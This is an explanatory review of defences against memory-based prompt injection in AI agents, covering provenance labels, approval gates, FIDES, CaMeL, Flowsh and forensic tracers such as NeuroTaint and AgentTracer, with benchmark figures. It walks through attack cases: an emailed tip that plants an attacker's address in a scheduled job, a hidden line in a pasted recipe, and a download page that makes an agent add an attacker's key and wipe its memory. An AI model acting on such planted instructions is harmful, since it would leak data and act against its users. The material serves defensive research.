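The usual rule comes from a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning on how information flows through programs. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) apply it to AI agents in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*. They write τ(b) for the sources attached to an item b when it arrives, and Π(b) for all the sources that have contributed to it. If the agent makes something new out of items b₁ to bₙ, the sources of the new item are

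Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = (τ(b₁) ∪ Π(b₁)) ∪ … ∪ (τ(bₙ) ∪ Π(bₙ)).

The symbol ∪ means union, so the new item inherits every source of every input. If the agent writes a shopping list from Ines's request and the recipe, the list has two sources, Ines and the recipe site. If it later combines the list with an email from Rui, the result has three. The set never shrinks, so an attacker can't hide the payload's source by having the agent reword it.

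In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value from one variable to the next. This doesn't work inside a language model, because nobody can reliably tell which words in the context led the model to write a particular sentence. A cautious system therefore assumes that all of them did. That is safe, but it lists the recipe site as a source for many sentences that the recipe didn't influence.

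### Labels on what the agent writes

The agent wrote the note about pickles in its own words, so a system that labels only incoming text would treat the note as the agent's own work, even though the idea came from the pickle company.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested a defence that signs each memory with the digital key of whoever wrote it. The defence failed against a payload that the agent had summarised, because the agent itself had written and signed the summary. The full design also records which earlier entries each memory came from, and it blocked the attack. Both tests used a scripted simulation, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often real models would save such a payload.

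A summary's wording can't replace a label either, because the model may leave out where the information came from. The system in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses the platform's own records to decide how far to trust a memory, regardless of how cautious the text sounds.

Skills need labels for the same reason. If an agent reads a web page and writes a skill based on it, the skill should inherit the page's label. Otherwise the payload comes back as a trusted instruction every time the agent uses the skill. A tool call can also hide a payload's origin. A model might read an attacker's address in a note and type it into a command, where it would look like new text. Maloyan and Namiot label the text of each tool call with every source in the model's context.

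These labels have to outlast the session. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for agents that saves a label with every file the agent creates or changes. When the agent reads the file in a later session, the new session inherits the label. The agent's commands cannot alter the label, because Flowsh discards any label they try to write.

### Maloyan and Namiot's gate

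Maloyan and Namiot designed their system for agents that run continuously on the owner's computer, such as the open-source OpenClaw. Each source tag names a channel, a person or account, and a device. The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust, rather than trusting a whole channel, because a group chat may include strangers.

A gate outside the model checks these tags before any action on a closed list of consequential ones. An action is consequential if its effects leave the agent's process, outlast the session, or change something that another person or program will read later. The list includes sending messages, contacting websites, installing skills, creating scheduled jobs, running most shell commands, and reading the contacts list, which the gate limits by default to ten times in 24 hours. The gate refuses any action that would change something but is not on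 the closed list.

The gate also requires that every item that could have influenced a listed action has a known source, and that the owner either trusts all of those sources or has approved the action. These items include everything that has appeared in the model's context since the session began. If the software cannot list them all, the gate blocks the action.

An approval covers one exact action. The software computes a short fingerprint, called a digest, from the kind of action, the items that influenced it, its details, its target and the owner's device. If any of these changes, the approval no longer matches. The approval also expires and works only once, so an attacker cannot reuse permission for one payment to make another.

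The owner gives the approval on a separate device that the model cannot write to, so nothing said in the chat can count as consent. In Yair's attack, Gemini's voice assistant treated the user's answer to a seemingly harmless question as consent.

### The emailed health check

Maloyan and Namiot's main example is an attack on OpenClaw. A stranger emails the agent's owner a tip about a daily health check that includes a web address the stranger controls. The agent summarises the email and saves a note containing the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the stranger's address.

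OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, but this doesn't help, because the owner asked for the job. Its approval system covers shell commands but does not check where the data in them came from.

With the gate, each item would have these sources:

| Item | Recorded source |
|---|---|
| Email containing the tip | The stranger |
| Note in the agent's memory | The stranger |
| Request to set up the health check | The owner |
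| Tool call that would create the job | The stranger and the owner |

The owner has not marked the stranger as trusted, so the gate refuses to create the job.

The gate would also refuse if the tip were genuine, because it can detect that a stranger's email influenced the job but not whether the stranger meant any harm. The owner would have to read the details on the approval device and decide. Maloyan and Namiot propose showing the whole action there but acknowledge that people may misread a long one. One mistaken approval could have lasting effects, since it can create a job that runs every day.

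### Warning the model or enforcing the label

A simpler defence is to tell the model that text came from outside and rely on it to be careful. OpenClaw already puts markers around outside content and adds a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot tested this by giving an unnamed reasoning model OpenClaw's warning, the stored note inside the markers, and the owner's request.

In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid command to create the job with the attacker's address. In the remaining trial it produced an empty command. In a two-stage version of the test, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.

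The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 75% to nearly 100% for the first result and 35% to 93% for the second, so the two versions may not differ. Maloyan and Namiot report no trials without the warning, so it may have helped slightly, but it clearly did not protect this model from this attack.

Some newer models respond much better to labels. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models in November 2026 as an office assistant that handled payments and reports over 60 simulated sessions. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model, such as a false bank account. A request that depended on the same detail came 1 to 40 sessions later.

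Motwani compared an agent without labels, one that could see the labels, and one whose software enforced them. That software asked a simulated user to confirm any untrusted detail before the agent acted on it, and the user wrongly approved one in ten planted details. The table gives the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
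|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used untrusted memories in the 566 cases where they had nothing else to base an action on. Llama used them in 347 of 349 such cases. Enforcement therefore made the careful models almost no more secure, but Llama and Terra needed it. A company that relies on a model's caution would have to retest the model after every update.

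All of Llama's remaining failures occurred when the simulated user confirmed something it should have refused. When that user approved half of the planted details, the rate rose from 5% to 15%. The payloads were also simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better against a model that only sees the labels.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Maloyan and Namiot prove that their gate is sound if the software around it meets seven conditions:

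- Every time the agent reads or writes a tracked item, it goes through a checkpoint that can record or check its sources.
- The software sets each item's original tag from an authenticated source, and the model cannot edit it.
- The software can list everything that may have influenced an action, and refuses the action if it cannot.
- Approvals arrive only through the separate channel, which the model cannot write to.
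- Each approval carries a signature or similar proof that nobody can forge, and the software verifies it.
- The software keeps a permanent record of used approvals, so that none works twice.
- Two different actions cannot in practice have the same digest.

Under these conditions, any action that the gate allows either depends only on trusted sources or has a fresh approval for that exact action. This holds because sources accumulate and never disappear, so an untrusted source will still be present when the gate checks the action. The conditions on approvals rule out forged, reused or mismatched approvals.

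The first condition may be the hardest to meet. If a skill writes to the disk without using the agent's normal tools, the action bypasses the gate. Maloyan and Namiot therefore say that the agent must also run in a sandbox. The theorem doesn't guarantee that trusted sources are harmless, either. If an attacker takes over a trusted colleague's account, the gate will let instructions from that account through.

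The published code includes 42 tests. Of these, 23 check the gate's decisions, and 13 check that OpenClaw contains the lines of code the argument relies on. Three replay the attack in a mock system, and three run it through an adapter that covers five of the design's ten checkpoints. Passing them means the code gave the expected answers in those cases.

Maloyan and Namiot have not reported how often the gate stops attacks on a working agent or how many ordinary tasks it interrupts. They have published a plan for a larger study that would measure attacks after 50 harmless turns, with at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence.

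### How FIDES and CaMeL limit the spread

In Maloyan and Namiot's design, a single email from a stranger can make every later action in the session untrusted, because the email stays in the model's context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model.

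When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text and gives the main model a placeholder. The model can have another tool send the placeholder's contents to a colleague without reading them itself. If it needs a summary, it can ask a second model that has no tools, and the summary goes into another placeholder. The main model can also open a placeholder, but doing so makes the model's context untrusted.

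Some tasks depend on what the text says, such as creating a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. Here FIDES lets the second model answer only yes or no, which leaves very little room for a hidden instruction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants into a placeholder, which the main model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker might still cause a false yes or a wrong date, but could not easily make the agent do something unrelated.

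FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of information. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text based on both. This can stop a leak even after a payload has influenced the agent.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without protection, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. A basic agent with the same checks also stopped every attack, but it and FIDES completed different percentages of tasks when there was no attack, as the table shows.

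| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four environments was 84% without checks, 42% for the basic agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. FIDES did worse in the travel tasks, where the basic agent could often use its tools without breaking a rule and GPT-4o sometimes confused the placeholders. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

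Many of the failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES prevents when the file is untrusted. The tested version also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which might have helped with some tasks.

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. One model turns the user's request into a plan written as code, and a second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted text. Like FIDES, CaMeL tracks labels on the data and checks them before the agent acts. But according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A CaMeL agent could summarise an email for a named colleague but could not read a to-do list and then work out which tools each item needed.

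In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. It also used about seven times as many tokens. Wen and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, and CaMeL might do better with a stronger model. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for FIDES, because the tests used different models.

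Neither set of results covers later sessions, because AgentDojo tests only single sessions. In principle, FIDES's rules also label data that a tool writes to storage. But Ouyang and Hou write that systems like FIDES do not keep labels when a model turns outside text into a new memory. If the label were lost at that step, Ines's agent would load the pickle note as trusted information on the day of the order.

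Wen and colleagues' system, AgentSys, limits what enters the main agent's memory during a task. The main agent specifies the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address, and a short-lived worker model reads the tool's output and fills them in. With GPT-4o-mini, 0.78% of attacks succeeded against AgentSys, compared with 30.66% against an undefended agent, and AgentSys completed slightly more tasks. When an automated attacker could refine its payloads, the success rate was 2.06%.

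This is indirect evidence about stored content. The main agent is less able to save text that never reaches it, and text that stays in an agent's context has repeated chances to influence it. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the payload arrived in the first round and 5.9% when it arrived in the third. But a field can still contain a payload, and AgentSys does not label the field's source. If Ines's agent asked a worker for "household preferences", the worker could return the pickle company's line.

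### When labels spread too far

An agent that works for months will read thousands of emails and web pages. If everything they influence becomes untrusted, the user might eventually have to approve almost every action.

Motwani measured this drawback by running the same assistant without attacks. With labels enforced, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 100% for Sonnet, Gemini and Llama without labels. The drop came from 15 genuine details, such as a supplier's new bank account, that reached the assistant only through outside documents. The assistant had to check each detail with the user the first time an action required it, which affected 15 of 105 requests (14%). It then saved the user's answer as trusted and did not ask again.

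The number of questions therefore depended on how many outside facts the assistant used, and repeating a request added no new questions. This is encouraging, but the simulated user always knew the right answer and the facts never changed. A real assistant would have to ask again whenever a fact changed, such as a supplier's bank account.

Showing labels without enforcing them interrupted users more often. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user. Every five sessions, the software merged memories about the same topic. If the user had confirmed a supplier's account and an old email also mentioned it, the merged memory inherited the email's untrusted label, as Denning's rule requires, and the assistant asked the user again. More than half of Gemini's questions (80 of 155) were about details the user had already given it. The enforcing version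 avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted memories.

The burden also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks and compared it with an unrestricted shell that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh reduced the number of approvals per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2, but the completion rate fell from 96% to 88%. With Flowsh, tasks that combined untrusted content with private information averaged about 2.5 approvals each, and the other tasks needed none.

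Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs of the tasks that combined the two when no one was available to approve anything, compared with 21 of 27 when it could ask for approval. Many useful jobs for an assistant combine them, such as answering a stranger's email with information from the user's calendar. Labels seem to leave much of an agent's work unaffected but make these tasks hard to complete without the user.

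Fewer requests may also make each one more useful. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request for approval concerned the attack itself. But the test used an ideal approver who always refused attacks and allowed everything else. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. They did not test whether Flowsh's more detailed requests would help people make better decisions.

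Ouyang and Hou try to limit the spread of untrusted labels by estimating how much each source influenced a new memory. The memory inherits an untrusted source's label only if its estimated influence is above a threshold. This would keep an irrelevant email from making everything else in the session untrusted, but it can also drop a label that matters.

In one simulation, the score is 0.90 the first time the agent rewrites the text and falls by 30% with each later rewrite, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the memory keeps its label through the first four rewrites and loses it at the fifth, when the system treats the memory as trusted. A lower threshold would keep the label but would also mark more harmless memories as untrusted.

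Another option is to let the user approve the information instead of each action. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a harmless email contains ten tasks. An agent that asks about every action would need ten approvals, but only one if the user endorses the whole email. Their system, Prudentia, can ask for either kind of approval. With the o4-mini model, it needed 19.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

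Endorsing an email is riskier than approving one action, because the user also endorses anything hidden in the email. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a compromise for stored memories. When the user confirms a piece of text, the system copies exactly what it displayed into a new trusted memory and leaves the original untrusted. The user could confirm a supplier's address without endorsing the rest of the email. For a payment, approving one exact action, as in Maloyan and Namiot, would still be safer, because even a correct account number can appear in a request for the wrong amount.

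### Text that the owner pastes

All this tracking depends on the first label being right. FIDES and Prudentia both treat the user's messages as trusted by default. The note that Ines's agent saved from the pasted recipe would therefore inherit a trusted label, and on the day of the order the agent's checks would work as designed and allow the pickles.

Maloyan and Namiot include the clipboard among the inputs that the software should track. But they give the owner's direct requests the owner's tag, and they do not explain how to separate a pasted passage from the typed words around it. If the software tagged the whole message as Ines's, their theorem would still hold. The theorem guarantees only that an allowed action depends on trusted sources or has an approval, and the stranger's text would count as coming from a trusted source.

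A newsletter that Ines forwards from her phone may also get her tag, because the gate identifies a sender by the account that delivered the message.

Files might be safer in a system like Flowsh, which gives unlabeled files a default label. In its example configuration, that label is untrusted. If Ines had given her agent the document with her dinner ideas, the agent would have treated the recipe as untrusted even though the website's name was gone. It would also have treated everything Ines had written there herself as untrusted, because Flowsh uses one label for a file's entire contents.

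A chat window that kept pasted text separate from the typed request could also treat that text as untrusted by default. The agent could still adjust the recipe for six people, but it would have to ask Ines before saving a preference from the recipe as her own or ordering something because of it. None of the tests of FIDES, Prudentia, Flowsh or Motwani's assistant examined this handling of pasted text, so its effect on real users is unknown. If Motwani's results carried over, the agent would ask the user roughly once for each pasted fact it later needed for an action.

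Ines could easily say whether she wants pickles with every order, but she might find it harder to confirm a supplier's bank account. Motwani points out that a real user might look up the answer in the same email that contained the false detail. If Ines did that and typed the attacker's account number into the chat, the agent would save it as her own trusted statement.

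## Tracing a harmful action back to its source afterwards

When an agent's checks fail to stop a harmful action, someone has to work out what caused it. Suppose Ines finds the jar of pickles in her delivery and complains to the company that makes her shopping agent. An investigator there would start with the order and work back through the stored note to the conversation eleven days earlier. Deleting the note would prevent more pickle orders, but the company would also want to know which text planted it, what else that text changed, and whether it reached other customers' agents.

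### Why a plain log is not enough

A plain log lists events chronologically. It might show that the agent loaded a note and then placed an order, but not that the note caused the order. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on execution provenance, meaning records of how an agent's inputs, actions and outputs depend on one another. In one example, an agent reads a web page and later sends an email. The log contains both events but doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

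More detailed logs cannot show whether one event depended on another, because that is a claim about what would have happened without the first event. To test it, an investigator has to rerun the agent without that event or have a system that tracked the flow of information during the original run. The survey therefore advises developers who want auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of their budget on making runs replayable.

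*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a deleted file. The log entry could look the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned memory caused it. By the paper's assessment, ordinary logs give partial evidence of where a threat entered, whether it persisted and what damage it did, but they do not directly show how the poisoned text changed the agent's plans, whether it spread to other agents, or why the harmful action happened when it did.

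Some logs also omit the step that connects two sessions. Leong (2026) notes in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* that a log of the model's tool calls includes memory searches the model requests, but not memories the surrounding software loads automatically. Xie and colleagues found that automatically loaded payloads came back every time, so an attacker's most reliable route may also leave no log entry. Developers can close this gap by logging every automatic load as a separate event. Even then, a memory read followed by an email is weak evidence of an attack, because many harmless emails also follow a memory read. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use that pattern as a detector.

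The hidden instruction may also have changed in the agent's memory. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), an agent that condenses many past episodes into one summary usually loses the record of where each came from. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes agents that act on a poisoned memory and then save what they did as a new memory. An investigator who deletes the first entry may leave the later ones in place.

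Tracing even a single incident through an application's code can take hours. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an AI research assistant that gave a user false information. Using its log, an analyst could rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, leaving a poisoned document in the assistant's own collection as the remaining explanation. But 1,518 function calls in the code could have brought that document in. The paper's tool, Origin, narrowed the search to the one correct call in each of eight test incidents. Origin is for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it does not cover agents like OpenClaw, where the model chooses the next step.

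### How NeuroTaint reconstructs the path

Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for links between untrusted content and an agent's later actions. Like FIDES, it uses taint propagation, but it analyses what an agent has done and does not block anything. The developer lists which tools are sources, such as web search and email, and which are sinks, such as sending a message or running code.

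NeuroTaint first builds a graph in which each tool call is a point and the connections show where content travelled. It saves this graph at the end of each session and reloads it at the start of the next. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source's label with it, so the label comes back if the agent later retrieves that memory. Retrieving a labelled memory does not raise an alert, because agents read their memories all the time. The analysis begins only when the agent uses a sink.

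NeuroTaint then compares the source's text with the details of the action in up to four stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source's text when the agent read it. This requires NeuroTaint to have been running at the time and able to alter the text.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 normally counts as a match.
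3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. The threshold is normally 0.60, but 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It splits a long source into passages of a few sentences and compares each passage separately.

The fourth stage would help with Ines's recipe. A line about pickles has little effect when a whole soup recipe is compared with a grocery order, but it would stand out if the order were compared with one short passage.

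Some payloads change an action without leaving any of their text in it. A false policy might make an agent forward a customer's message to the wrong address, though the forwarded message contains nothing from the policy. If the four stages find no match but the graph connects a source to the action, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder and prompts a language model to assess whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. If the model's output is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action. When there are several possible sources, it replaces them one at a time.

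The answer is a prediction by a model that has read two versions of the history. Running the agent again without the source would give stronger evidence, although an agent's behaviour can vary from run to run. Removing one source at a time could also miss a source that contributed to the action. If two web pages had both contained the line about pickles, the agent might still have ordered pickles with either page removed.

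### Results on TaintBench

Cai, Tang and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled these connections, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks (software for building agents). In half of them, content from a source reaches or influences a sink. In one scenario, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later. The main tests used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent's model. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted an alert if it appeared in at least three runs.

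NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 (92.1% of its alerts were correct) and a recall of 0.935 (it found 93.5% of the real connections). FIDES had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540. The table shows how many scenarios of each kind produced an alert.

| Kind of scenario | Correct result | Scenarios | NeuroTaint alerts | FIDES alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or partly copied text | Alert | 60 | 60 | 45 |
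| Small fragments of a long source | Alert | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text reworded over several steps | Alert | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Content carried across sessions or agents | Alert | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence without copied text | Alert | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other real connections | Alert | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Same topic but no influence | No alert | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Facts the model already knew | No alert | 6 | 1 | 3 |
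| Other harmless scenarios | No alert | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 cases where content was carried across sessions or agents, which is the most relevant result for delayed attacks. It missed the other two because rewording or passing through memory had left the content too different from the original to reach the similarity threshold. FIDES found only five, mainly because its labels were lost when a session ended in these tests. It also raised no alerts in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses overall and might be due to how the researchers connected it to them. The comparison is good evidence for saving labels between sessions, but weaker evidence about FIDES's value as a defence, since FIDES is meant to block actions rather than trace them.

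NeuroTaint's recall was lowest on Mem0, a popular system for giving agents long-term memory, at 0.700, compared with 0.900 on two other frameworks built around memory. The Mem0 figure is rough because it represents seven of ten scenarios. It is still a concern because a payload that waits for a later session has to pass through this kind of software.

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action shared a topic but were otherwise unconnected. If Ines had read an article about pickles and then decided for herself to order some, her order would resemble the article too. People often ask an agent about something they have just read, so such cases may be more common in real use than in TaintBench.

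The even split between positive and negative scenarios also makes the precision higher than it would be in most real logs. NeuroTaint raised false alarms in 8% of the negative scenarios. If only one action in a hundred came from untrusted content, the same error rates would produce more than eight false alarms for every correct alert. This would be a serious problem for a company that scans all its logs, but less so for an investigator who already has one harmful action to explain.

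A second review could remove some of the false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 alerts to decide which actions were unsafe, it dismissed all 16 false alerts but also eight correct ones. However, it was instructed to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive content, and real logs would not contain such clues.

There are other reasons to expect lower scores in practice. The researchers wrote both the tool and the benchmark, though two of them checked every scenario and they fixed the labels before comparing the systems. All 20 frameworks share a set of scenario templates, so the 400 scenarios are less varied than they might appear. When the agent's model was Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547 and precision to 0.889. Cai, Tang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often refused before reaching the sink, which would have left nothing to trace, but the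 recall figure doesn't distinguish these refusals from connections that NeuroTaint missed.

### Working back from one suspicious action

An investigator needs to know whether untrusted text caused an action and, if so, which text. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to answer this. It starts with one action that someone has already identified as suspicious, such as deleting a file.

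In the main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Hidden instructions on the download page make the agent add the attacker's access key to the user's account and then clear its own working memory. After someone notices the cleared memory, an investigator traces it back, discovers the access key, and can revoke it before the attacker uses it again.

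AgentTracer finds the suspicious action in the log and extracts the section starting from the last user request before that action. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out what led to each tool call, and connects the calls in a graph. This separates the attacker's steps from the user's task even when the agent alternates between them.

AgentTracer then works out what the user's request allowed. A request to send a report, for instance, also allows the agent to find and read the report. AgentTracer checks each tool call's action, its target and any conditions, such as a limit on the payment amount. A call that fails any of these checks counts as a departure from the request.

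Finally, AgentTracer follows the departures backwards from the suspicious action. If the trail begins with outside content, AgentTracer reports a prompt injection and identifies the log line where that content entered. Otherwise, it does not attribute the action to an injection, because the agent may have made a mistake.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful single-session attacks, which they mixed into five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. It identified the correct entry point in 94.17% of cases. On average, it recovered 90.25% of the attacker's tool calls, and 93.56% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack. In a separate test on 100 logs without attacks, it wrongly marked 3.5% of legitimate steps as departures from the user's request.

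Yao and colleagues also compared AgentTracer with other methods on 100 attacks. AgentTracer and NeuroTaint each detected 98% of the attacks, but AgentTracer located the correct entry point in 94% and NeuroTaint in only 40%. The coding agent Codex, working directly from the logs, located it in 70%, and the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues had proposed located it in 43%. Yao and colleagues rebuilt some of the competing tools from their published descriptions, so the originals might do better. But NeuroTaint's result shows that a tool can raise a correct alert and still trace it to the wrong text. TaintBench's scores count correct alerts, so they are incomplete for an investigator.

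AgentTracer's usual analysis stops at the nearest user request, so it would not trace Ines's grocery order back to the session in which the agent saved the note. Yao and colleagues propose an extension for trails that end at a stored item. The tool searches older logs for the call that created or changed the item, builds a graph of that earlier session and joins the two graphs.

They tried this on 45 cross-session attacks from the study behind XSPI-Bench and located the entry point in more than 85%, or at least 39. If the number was 39, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 94%. They excluded this result from their formal evaluation because the cases were too few and too similar to support a general conclusion. The method also needs a log entry from when the agent saved the item, which a separate program that chooses memories in the background might not create.

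### The records an agent has to keep

Neither tool can trace a connection if the necessary records are missing. The survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues lists what agents should record about their memories, tools and other inputs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log that also records the exact approval request shown to the user and a digital fingerprint of each source the agent read. The table combines the parts of both proposals that would help explain Ines's order.

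| Event | What to record | In Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
| Text reaches the agent | Source, time and a fingerprint of the text | The recipe she pasted |
| The agent saves a memory | What the memory is based on, when it was saved and by which program | The note about pickles |
| A memory changes | The previous version and the reason for the change | Any later merging of the note with others |
| The agent loads a memory | The request, the items loaded and what used them | The note, loaded for the weekly groceries |
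| The agent acts | The tool, its exact inputs, where they came from and the result | The order, with the pickles linked to the note |
| A person approves an action | Who approved it, when, and what the screen showed | No approval, because the agent did not ask |
| Someone deletes a memory | The reason and the actions that had relied on it | The note, after her complaint |

The survey also recommends recording whether the software observed each connection in the history directly, someone inferred it later, or the agent reported it. An entry showing that the agent loaded a note is an observation. NeuroTaint's conclusion that the note caused the order would be an inference, and an investigator should not give the two equal weight.

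Existing systems keep only part of this history. All the memory systems in the survey's comparison track writes and retrievals to some extent, but none fully supports handling contradictory memories or checking a memory against its evidence. None of the 25 benchmarks the survey catalogues tests the complete chain from evidence through memory to an action and its repair.

### Missing reasoning, privacy and retention

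AgentTracer depends on the agent's written reasoning, which many logs will not include. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this reasoning out of their design because its form varies between models, it may reveal private or proprietary information, and a model provider's contract may forbid recording it. When Yao and colleagues replaced the graph AgentTracer builds from the reasoning with one that connected tool calls in order of time, it located 74% of entry points instead of 91% and recovered 59% of the attacker's steps instead of 90%.

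Even when the reasoning is available, it is only the model's own account of why it acted. According to the survey, a model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions. AgentTracer checks that the tool calls described in the reasoning took place, but this does not prove that the stated reason was the real one.

A complete record would also be a privacy risk, because it could contain passwords, confidential documents and years of personal memories in one place. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The log contains fingerprints and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy of a web page matches what the agent read, but it cannot recreate the page if the attacker has since changed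 it and nobody kept a copy.

Companies can also protect privacy by deleting logs quickly, but the logs may then be gone before a delayed attack acts. If the shopping company deleted its logs after a week, the record of Ines's recipe would have been deleted four days before the agent ordered the pickles, while the note would have remained. *MemMark* (2026) considers a similar situation, in which the final contents of memory survive but the prompts, tool calls and other records do not.

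A company could keep all its logs for as long as any memory created from them exists, but for some users that might mean forever. A less intrusive option would be to store a short history with each memory, giving its source, date and fingerprint, and delete the rest of the session on the normal schedule. An investigator could then identify the recipe as the note's source, but couldn't replay the conversation. Deleting a harmful memory could also erase its history, so the investigator should copy the history first.

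The agent must not be able to alter these records. In AgentTracer's example, the attack made the agent clear its own working memory, and the tool could reconstruct what happened only because the attacker couldn't reach the log. The Agent Flight Recorder links each entry to the one before it, which makes later edits, deletions and reordering detectable. In tests it caught all such changes and added about 48 microseconds per event. It cannot guarantee that every event reaches the log, or that new entries are true once an attacker controls the computer.

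### Before the agent reads the text

Both tracing tools begin at intake, so they have no record of Ines copying the recipe on Monday. The same would be true if she had downloaded it or her brother had forwarded it to her in an email. The trail can lead back to the downloaded file or forwarded email that the agent read, but an investigator would need other evidence to find out where Ines or her brother got the recipe.

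The trail can end even sooner when the text was pasted. NeuroTaint defines a source as a tool that may return an attacker's content, and Ines's chat message did not come from a tool. Its example settings also treat memory as a source, so it could probably trace the order back to the note, but it would have no untrusted source for the note itself.

AgentTracer uses the user's request to determine what the agent was allowed to do, on the assumption that an attacker cannot change that request. But Ines's request contained the hidden line about the household's wish for pickles, so AgentTracer could classify remembering it as something she had asked for and report no attack.

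The investigator might learn more from Ines's own files. Her browser history might show that she visited the recipe site on Monday, but not what she copied. If she still has the document with her dinner ideas, the hidden line should be in it. Finding the same line on the recipe site would link the pickle company to the note.
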